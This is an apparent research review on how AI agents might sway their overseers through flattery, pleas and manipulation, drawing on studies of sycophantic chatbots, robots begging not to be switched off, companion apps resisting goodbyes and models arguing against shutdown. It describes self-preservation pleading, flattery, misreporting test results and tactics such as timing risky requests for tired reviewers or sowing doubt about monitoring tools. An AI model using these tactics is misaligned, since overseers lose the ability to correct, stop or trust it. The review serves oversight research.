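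*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) suggests that extra flattery adds little to people's satisfaction because ordinary chatbots already flatter them so much. Naveed and Fain gave one AI model four personas: its default manner, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and an "objective" one that put accuracy first. In one experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four. Ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the default and either sycophantic persona. With about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

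By default, the model tended to side with users, agreeing with their stated view 72 to 80% of the time on tests where it could agree or disagree. People rated the objective persona lower than the default on all three measures, including trust, where it scored 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26. But under repeated pushback on factual questions, the objective persona ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic persona.

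People using the objective persona became less confident in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the default, though the statistical evidence for this difference was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Lower confidence could help an overseer, since doubt may prompt her to check the records. The personas did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions or, in a second experiment with 198 people, how well they revised an email.

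Companies have some reason to leave the flattery in. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people who had a choice picked a sycophantic AI system over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the *more* sycophantic version of their chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, so people may like about as much flattery as they already get.

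### Models trained to be warm

A company could try to make its agent friendly without making it agree with everything. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suggest this is difficult. They trained five models on conversations rewritten in a warmer style, then compared them with the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

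The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief along with the question, and to nearly 12 when the user expressed sadness. Three of the models were given the same training in a cold, concise style instead, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. So the warm style, not retraining in general, probably caused the extra errors.

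This research tested models, not their users, but it complements Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone alone does not change people's judgments. Training for warmth may still change what the system tells them. If an overseer asks, "This only affects the test server, right?", an agent trained for warmth may be more likely to say yes when the answer is no. Ordinary safety tests might not reveal the problem, since the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, with one exception, did as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

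Some models give way to users much more readily than others. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asking again after the user had expressed the opposite preference. The models reversed their answers between 5% and 56% of the time, and more capable models did so less often. The average was 32% for workplace topics and 13% for health. An organisation could therefore avoid some of the problem through its choice of agent, though these questions were about advice, not risky commands.

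### Do warnings help?

If flattery works partly because people don't notice it, a warning might protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Each discussed a real personal conflict for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

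The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw no label, while the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last banner repeated this warning and added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

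The table gives each banner's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the two measures of influence.

| Banner | Moral trust in the AI | Perceived objectivity | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No significant effect | No significant effect | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
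| Sycophancy and its harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. They also made people less likely to want to use it again. But they did not make people feel significantly less in the right or significantly more willing to repair the conflict.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. The two explicit warnings reduced the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit of 0.15 or more. For feeling in the right, the intervals for both explicit warnings extend past 0.15, so a small benefit remains possible.

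The confidence interval in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment implies that the endorsing system raised participants' feeling of being in the right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations compared with the critical one. Even if a warning lowered that feeling by 0.20 standard deviations, it would remove only about a third of the increase. The warning experiment could not measure this share directly because it had no group with a non-sycophantic chatbot.

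The warnings also didn't reduce how understood and cared for people felt. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings, while a warning affects only people's deliberate opinion of the system. Chan and Sengupta's shoppers showed a similar difference between feelings and deliberate opinion. An overseer who says she doesn't trust her agent's compliments may still be influenced by them.

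### A reviewer praised for approving quickly

In the chatbot experiments, people judged their own quarrels, opinions and guesses. An overseer judges an agent's proposal, so sycophancy would have a different effect. A sycophantic agent agrees with the overseer, so it may drop a request if she says the command looks dangerous. Its agreement would strengthen whatever leaning she already had, which would usually be towards approval, since Claude Code users accept about 97% of permission requests.

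Praise can push a reviewer in one direction regardless of her opinion. Suppose an agent calls a reviewer decisive whenever she approves a request within seconds, and says nothing when she takes ten minutes. It may do this only because training has taught it to sound pleased when a task moves forward. The praise would weaken oversight only if it led her, on later requests, to skip checks that would have caught a problem.

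The first step is plausible because people enjoy validation, and praise for speed also suggests to her that good work is fast. She could start approving faster without thinking any better of herself or the agent. But enjoying praise is very different from believing that a particular command is safe. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, validation had little effect on certainty unless it came with one-sided facts.

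A developer who reviews code carefully may not take the same care when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers who work with coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not significant. If an agent praised one of the careful reviewers for her thorough code reviews, the praise would be accurate, but it could falsely reassure her about how she handles permission requests.

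When flattery makes a reviewer check less, the harm depends on how much she was checking before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she catches 90% of dangerous requests when she opens the files involved and 30% when she reads only the prompt. If she opens the files for 40% of requests, she catches 54% of the dangerous ones. If praise for speed halves the number she opens, she catches 42%. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of the planted commands, so flattery could hardly have lowered that rate much. Flattery may be more dangerous where people still read carefully, as they seem to do with an agent's plans or before a release.

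Auditors are the closest human parallel to overseers of AI, because they check the accounts of clients who have good reason to be nice to them. Newswise describes an experiment by Koch and Salterio with 144 experienced German auditors, in which those with more affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts. But affinity is different from flattery, and the researchers measured it rather than creating it.

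Two studies tested ingratiation, or trying to make oneself liked to gain influence. *The effects of client management concessions and ingratiation attempts on auditors' trust* (Messier, Robertson and Simon, 2015) found that it increased less experienced auditors' trust only marginally, and only when the client's manager had first given way on a correction. The concession itself had a clearer effect, leading auditors to trust the manager more and propose smaller corrections overall. An AI agent that promptly withdraws one request might likewise gain more goodwill for the next one than by offering a compliment.

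*The Effects of Ingratiation and Client Incentive on Auditor Judgment* (Robertson, 2010) found that auditors were more likely to comply with an ingratiating client who had little incentive to influence them than with one who had a strong incentive. Auditors seem to discount friendliness when they can see a motive for it. An AI agent has no bonus that depends on the outcome, so its praise may seem disinterested, even if its training rewarded it for getting tasks approved.

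Nobody seems to have tested directly whether praise makes the overseer of an AI system check less or approve more. The study by Yu and colleagues, in which code reviewers became more lenient towards agents over several months, did not measure praise. An experiment could randomly assign reviewers to an agent that praises quick approvals, one that praises careful checking, or one that gives only neutral acknowledgements. Some of the agents' requests should be dangerous, and the experiment would need to record which files reviewers opened as well as which requests they refused. If praise for speed reduced refusals but left checking unchanged, that would suggest the cause was trust or reluctance to offend, and requiring reviewers to open the files would not solve the problem.

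## Sympathy, guilt and attachment

An overseer who has to interrupt, correct or shut down a system may feel that she is harming it. Refusing a single request rarely feels that way, because the system carries on working. Sympathy, guilt and attachment therefore matter most when she has to stop the system, and they can affect her decision without changing how dangerous she thinks it is.

Suppose an overseer thinks a system has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm if it keeps running, and that shutting it down will cause 8 units of harm through lost service. The expected harm of leaving it running is 10 units, so she should shut it down. If the system begs her not to, and the shutdown now feels like 11 units of harm instead of 8, she may leave it running. Her estimate of the probability of harm would still be 10%, so a colleague who asked her for it wouldn't notice the change.

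Sympathy is concern for someone who seems to be suffering or in trouble. Guilt is the bad feeling that comes from believing one has hurt someone or let them down, or is about to. Both can arise within seconds, for example when an incident responder reads a plea from a system they have never used before. Attachment is a lasting bond with a particular individual. It builds over weeks or months without any plea, and it can make even a better replacement unwelcome. Unlike a reaction to a plea, it could affect a slow release decision as well as an emergency stop.

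### Switching off a robot

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people switch off a robot. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants spent eight minutes playing a cooperative code-breaking game with a small robot that could move its face. The robot's suggestions were either clever or poor, and its manner was either agreeable or pushy. Participants knew that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed down as they turned the dial.

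In an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, all 38 people in the analysis switched off a robot that begged them not to. They took 34.5 seconds on average if the robot was both intelligent and agreeable, 15 to 18 seconds if it had only one of these qualities, and 11.8 seconds if it had neither. Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and the researchers urge great care with the results. Since the robot begged in every condition, the experiment can't show whether begging made any difference. It does suggest that people are slower to switch off a capable, pleasant machine, and most companies want their AI agents to be capable and pleasant.

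*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. Nao was social with half of them, telling jokes and stories about itself, and functional with the other half, keeping to the task. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With half of each group, Nao objected to being switched off and said it was afraid of the dark.

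When Nao objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. The style of the earlier interaction did not significantly affect this choice. Some of the 14 people who left it on gave more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they did not want to act against its will, and three said they had been given a free choice. Two said they were curious whether it would go on interacting, two said they were afraid of doing something wrong, and one said the objection was a surprise.

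Horstmann and colleagues expected people to hesitate longest after a social interaction followed by an objection, but the opposite happened among those who switched Nao off.

| Earlier interaction | Average hesitation if Nao objected | Average hesitation if Nao was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

They suggest that a sudden emotional outburst from a machine-like robot confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. The 14.4-second figure comes from about 14 people whose times varied widely, so a few very slow people may account for much of it. But if the explanation is right, a businesslike agent is not necessarily safer than a chatty one, because its overseer would be less prepared for a plea.

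People liked the social Nao more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards but did not hesitate longer. The stress could still matter to an overseer who has to shut systems down repeatedly, since she may start to avoid shutting them down. The experiment did not test this, because no participant had to shut the robot down more than once.

Nearly a third of Horstmann's participants left Nao on, while all 38 of Bartneck's switched their robot off. If each of Bartneck's participants had had a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that none would refuse is about one in a million. The most likely reason for the difference is that Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's could choose. Horstmann and colleagues also describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which a robot received the electric shocks. Every participant went up to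 the maximum voltage, despite showing compassion for the robot and being visibly uncomfortable. So people can feel sympathy and still act, at least when somebody tells them to. An overseer with a clear duty to stop a system under stated conditions is more like Bartneck's participants, and one who may stop it if she sees fit is more like Horstmann's.

Leaving Nao on was also harmless. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether a plea would stop trained overseers who have evidence that the system is dangerous, and it would probably stop far fewer than 30% of them. But overseers may be the kind of people who respond to pleas, since Nao's objection made people hesitate longer only if they were enthusiastic about technology or had few negative attitudes towards robots.

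A system can evoke sympathy by the way it moves, without pleading for it. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as though it was watching with interest. The researcher then asked them to switch it off to prevent overheating. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they usually do when a robot shuts down, and the arm collapsed. 17 of these 20 students described the movement in terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the other 20, the arm first folded slowly into itself. Only 3 of them described this movement negatively, and most of the 20 thought the arm was going to sleep or returning to its place.

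A gentler shutdown might therefore make an overseer less reluctant to use the off switch. But the students also rated the arm that folded itself up as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive, and Bartneck's participants hesitated longest over a robot that was agreeable and clever. A gentler shutdown could therefore make the overseer more reluctant the next time. Most AI agents have no body, so the nearest equivalent to how the arm shuts down may be the wording of a final message.

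### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Researchers scripted the robots' pleas, but some commercial products make similar appeals on their own. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. They had another AI model play the user in 200 short conversations with each app and say goodbye at the end of each one. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional appeals to keep the user from leaving, with rates for individual apps ranging from 13.5% to 59%. The sixth app, which focuses on well-being, never did this.

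De Freitas and colleagues sorted the replies into six tactics. They then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and could then leave or keep talking.

| Tactic | What the app does | Share of manipulative replies | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | Wishes the user well | – | 16 | 0.2 |
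| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% | 42 | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

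Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%. All five tested tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. Guilt did not explain any of the increase, even when the app implied that leaving would hurt it. Curiosity explained why people stayed when the app hinted at something they would miss. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words but not the extra time, because angry people wrote short replies to correct the chatbot or complain.

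Politeness seems to have mattered too. In 250 conversations the researchers read where the person replied after the manipulative message, 43% of the replies were courteous, and in 75% the person repeated that they were leaving. Such an appeal would therefore probably delay most overseers rather than change their minds. Implying hurt delayed people by about 26 seconds on average, which matters only if the system can do damage in that time, as an agent deleting files can.

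Crude appeals can also backfire. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Their average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after an appeal that implied hurt, and 43 after a hint at something they would miss. An overseer who would resent an agent for begging might not notice anything wrong if it mentioned an interesting unfinished result just as she was about to stop it.

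De Freitas and colleagues think guilt might have more influence in a closer relationship. They found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but they tested this only for the fear of missing out, and 15 minutes is too short for attachment to form. Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) examined longer relationships, using diaries and interviews with 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. Some companions claimed to need the user's care or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study can show that such appeals occur, but with 16 people and no comparison group, it can't show how often they work.

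### Do general-purpose models plead?

The makers of companion apps profit when users stay, but an overseer is more likely to work with a general-purpose model, which can also produce sentimental messages. *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (The News International, October 2026) described a joke in which people told ChatGPT they were about to delete the app, and it replied with personal farewells based on its memory of them. More seriously, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that in fictional tests the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers.

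Evidence that models resist shutdown is weaker than it first appears. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a test in which a model answers a series of questions and learns that asking for the next one will shut it down. Some models found a way to keep answering. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when told how to comply, and also when given a reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system would replace them. These tests measured what the models did, though, and a model that complies with a shutdown could still say something that makes its overseer feel terrible.

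A test in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a model as resisting shutdown if it pleads, bargains, uses the person's guilt, or asks for a backup of itself. Saying goodbye, comforting the person or being sentimental does not count. This is a sensible way to judge the model's intentions, but it does not measure the effect on the overseer. A model that thanks her warmly and tells her not to feel bad would pass, yet she might find it harder to switch off than one that argues.

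### Attachment and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

The clearest case of attachment affecting a developer's decision involved users rather than overseers. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, previously ChatGPT's default model. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

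Many protesters described something close to a relationship with the chatbot. The Free Press Journal reports that Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the week of the withdrawal. Over 33% called the chatbot more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion. The company heard from the people who posted about losing the model, who are unlikely to be typical of its users.

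On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day. Users protested again, and a petition drew over 21,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The company was also facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). Some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

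OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o as a product decision, not an emergency stop, so the case does not show that attachment would prevent a company from shutting down a system it believed to be dangerous. But the protests helped keep a model with a reputation for pleasing people in use for another six months. The people who decided to keep it need not have felt any attachment themselves, and GPT-4o did not have to ask them to keep it, because attached customers were complaining and might cancel their subscriptions.

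### If the sympathy is warranted

The Nao robot was not afraid of the dark, so people who spared it out of pity were mistaken. But if some AI systems can be harmed, the 3 extra units in the earlier example might reflect real harm, and an overseer who felt nothing would overlook it. People with power over others have often found it convenient to believe that they do not suffer, which is a reason not to dismiss sympathy too quickly.

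Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that retiring language models is wrong and that developers should avoid it, because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences as its most speculative concern about retiring them, but the company still takes some steps in response. It promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences.

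One can accept that AI systems may have interests and still deny that an overseer should weigh them when deciding whether to switch a system off. Her evidence about those interests is poor. A plea is evidence only if systems that can be harmed plead more often than systems that can't, and developers can train either kind to plead or to stay quiet. She also has little time, and pausing a system usually harms it less than deleting it. If the weights are saved, someone can restart it later, whereas the damage from a dangerous system may be permanent. Tessera and Janus's objection to irreversible steps has much less force against a pause. Finally, if pleas worked, systems that plead would tend to stay in use, and developers could unintentionally select for pleading.

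On this view, a separate process should examine the question beforehand, with time to study the system and to hear from people who disagree. Anthropic's retirement interviews are an early example. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was its first model to go through the full process. The interviews are also imperfect evidence, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic acknowledges context can shape the answers. According to *Model Welfare*, a summary of the system card for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, that model considers retirement acceptable if its weights are archived and not deleted. If its answers are a good guide to its interests, pausing it would be a minor matter.

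The weakness of this reply is that a separate process may achieve nothing. Anthropic does not commit to acting on the preferences it records, and because it earns money from new models, it is not a neutral judge of whether to retire old ones. If an overseer's concern went to a committee that never changed anything, it would still be ignored. The process would also have to take place before any shutdown that destroys something nobody can restore.

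If the organisation did find that shutdowns harm a certain kind of system, it could include that harm in its rules for when to stop one. In the example, the loss from a shutdown would rise from 8 units to 11, and the overseer would be right to leave the system running at a 10% risk. But the same 3 units would count for every system of that kind, including those that do not object to being shut down.

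## Which states an AI can induce, and when that is manipulation

A system may plead with its overseer because it has learned to imitate fiction, or because its training rewarded whatever kept it running. Either way, she may feel the same pity and delay shutting it down. Philosophers disagree, however, on how to decide whether the system has manipulated her.

Overseers need AI systems to influence them. An agent that discovers an intruder ought to alarm someone, so a rule against affecting overseers' emotions would forbid useful warnings. Prohibiting only false statements would still permit a lot of flattery and nagging.

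### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes it as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Deception, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation, deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's options.

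Suppose an agent wants permission to change a payment system.

| Kind of influence | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Shows the overseer all its test results, including two failures, and explains why it still recommends the change |
| Deception | Reports that the tests passed, although it never ran them |
| Coercion | Locks the payment system until she approves |
| Manipulation without a lie | Asks again every few minutes until she gives in |

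The last row is the hardest to define. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging, which is done openly, among tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative. The list also includes guilt trips and making someone more afraid of an option.

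Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that, by the manipulator's own standards, that person should not. On this account, an agent would manipulate its overseer if it tried to make her more afraid than it thought she should be. *Interpersonal Manipulation* accepts that the account explains many standard cases, but argues that it fails where it matters most. The account also has trouble with nagging, which works more by pressure than by tricks. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that pressure and trickery are forms of the same thing.

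*From knowing too little to knowing too much*, by Farina, explains Michael Klenk's view that negligence can be enough for manipulation, even if the manipulator intends nothing. Someone who spreads misinformation online without caring whether it is true can manipulate readers just as a deliberate liar can. Both count as manipulation because the readers end up with beliefs or feelings they would not otherwise have had, and cannot see the real reasons behind the influence.

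### A test with two questions

An organisation that relies on overseers can't wait for philosophers to settle the definition of manipulation. It can identify most of the influences that should worry it by asking two questions.

1. *Do the facts warrant the feeling?* The feeling should concern something real and be about as strong as the matter deserves.
2. *Would the influence survive disclosure?* If the overseer knew how it was affecting her, and why it took the form it did, would she still accept it as a good reason for her decision?

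Suppose an agent frightens its overseer by truthfully reporting an intruder. The facts warrant her fear, and she would want a real intruder to frighten her, so the warning passes both tests. But if the agent dwelt on the attack and barely mentioned the permissions it wanted, because similar messages had won approval during training, its request would fail the second test. If she learned why the message was so lopsided, she would probably want to read more about the permissions before granting them.

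An agent that flatters only because training rewarded flattery fails on both questions. It would have praised the overseer whatever she had done, so the facts don't warrant her pleasure, and she would not accept its habit of complimenting everyone as a reason to trust its next request.

Asking whether the facts warrant a state does not reveal a problem with timing. Suppose an agent sends its riskiest requests at the end of a shift, when the overseer is tired. The facts fully warrant her tiredness, because she has been working for eight hours. Disclosure does reveal the problem, because she would not accept "I wanted to go home" as a reason for approving a command. Her answer would be the same whether the agent chose the moment or a long task happened to finish then.

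The question about disclosure is whether she would *accept* the influence, because an influence can keep working on people after they reject it. The shoppers who dismissed a store's flattery still liked the store slightly more, and warnings about a sycophantic chatbot reduced people's trust in it more clearly than they reduced its effect on them.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested what happens when people learn that an AI system is trying to influence them. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side and concealed this aim. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was about the same, at 13.1 points, when a prominent label identified the chatbot as an AI. It fell to 6.3 points when people also read the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction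 to conceal its goal.

About half of the influence therefore disappeared. The experiment can't show whether the other half came from arguments that people still considered sound or from an influence they disliked but could not overcome.

Merely telling people that an AI will try to change their minds may have less effect. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories people believed. Belief fell by 9.1 points among people who were warned and 10.9 among those who were not. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. One possible explanation for the contrast is that people find an open attempt to persuade them less suspicious than an order to hide one.

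A much smaller experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, a chatbot received these measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them about it, the advantage shrank to 0.33 points.

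But people's *opinions* also moved further towards the adaptive chatbot's position, by about 0.57 points, and the study found no clear evidence that disclosure changed this. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so people may have responded differently afterwards because they had already had two conversations. The researchers did not check whether the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly.

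### Whether intent matters

On Noggle's account, manipulation requires an aim, and Akbulut and colleagues also describe it as deliberate. A model that flatters people because raters preferred flattery may have no such aim. On Klenk's account, the flattery could still count as manipulation if, for instance, the model's developer noticed it and did not care enough to fix it.

A single message has the same effect on an overseer whichever account is right. Unearned praise is just as pleasant, and she is just as tired when a request comes at the end of a shift, whatever the reason for it. To protect her, an organisation therefore doesn't need to prove what the model intended before it responds, and it could rarely do so reliably.

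Intent does affect the size of the risk. An agent with an aim can save its influence for the requests where that influence would do the most harm. The alert reviewer from earlier catches 84% of dangerous actions, or 69% when she is reassured. Suppose she is reassured a quarter of the time. If dangerous requests arrive at random, she catches about 80% of them. If the agent sends them all while she is reassured, she catches 69%, even though she feels no different from day to day.

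The reason an agent praises its overseer also affects whether a remedy lasts. Removing praise from the agent's messages should solve the problem if the praise was only a habit left over from training, but an agent that seeks approval may look for another way to get it.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The researchers count even a failed attempt as harmful, because it is meant to undermine a person's ability to decide. This broader view suits oversight better, because an agent that tries and fails to frighten its overseer into approving something has still given her reason to watch it more closely.

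### What happened when a model had orders to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five rounds while it tried to move them towards a position chosen in advance.

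In one version, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, while in the other it had only a hidden goal and was told not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their views. In the policy experiments, for example, they could give part of their bonus to a campaigning organisation the researchers had invented.

For the policy conversations, another AI model checked every response for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, turning people against others, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and turning people against others were the most common.

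More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the two did not differ significantly. Instructing the model to manipulate made a clear difference in only a few comparisons. It strengthened more people's existing views about the investments and reversed more people's preferences between supplements.

The researchers also looked at which cues were associated with a change of belief. People were *less* likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations that turned them against others or made them doubt their surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

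These associations don't show that frightening people is ineffective. The researchers did not assign cues at random, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The study shows that a model will make emotional appeals, sometimes without being told to, but it doesn't show that the appeals worked on people's emotions, because the researchers did not report whether anyone felt afraid or guilty.

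The finding about doubt may be more relevant to oversight, although applying it there is an inference. An overseer depends on monitoring tools and colleagues for independent information about an agent. If the agent led her to doubt these sources without good reason, she would have to rely more on the agent, and she might feel careful and sceptical as she did.

In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants responded differently from those in Britain or the United States, so an organisation with reviewers in several countries can't assume that a test on one group applies to the others.

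### Hidden goals and pleasant manners

The list of eight cues did not include charm or praise. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave their model a wider choice. Their 233 participants considered imaginary situations about buying something or handling a personal problem, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent, and rated them again.

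One group had a neutral agent that tried to help them. A second group had an agent with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had an agent with a similar goal and a set of established psychological tactics.

| Agent | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of handling a personal problem | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (purchases) |
|---|---|---|---|
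| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

The purchase figures come from the paper's results. The abstract gives different figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden goal, but the pattern is the same.

Adding psychological tactics did not lead more people to harmful choices, and it may have made the agent's manipulation easier to notice. Still, more than three quarters of the people who talked to either manipulative agent found it helpful. With roughly 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate increase in harmful choices from the tactics. The neutral agent also gave good advice while the manipulative agents gave bad advice, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of manipulation.

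When the agent could choose its tactics, it most often tried to please people, doing so in 30% of its responses about purchases and 46% of those about personal problems. It used guilt in only 2% and 5%, respectively. Akbulut and colleagues found guilt among the most common cues, but they didn't count attempts to please, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. An organisation that searched an agent's messages only for threats and guilt trips could miss its most common tactic.

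### Information persuades better than psychological techniques

Large persuasion experiments give reason to doubt that emotion is the main danger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

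Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were less persuasive than that instruction. Each extra factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than one point.

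Costello, Pennycook and Rand found a similar pattern when a chatbot had to argue against a conspiracy theory without evidence or reasoning. It told more stories and appealed more to empathy, but reduced belief by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the ordinary version.

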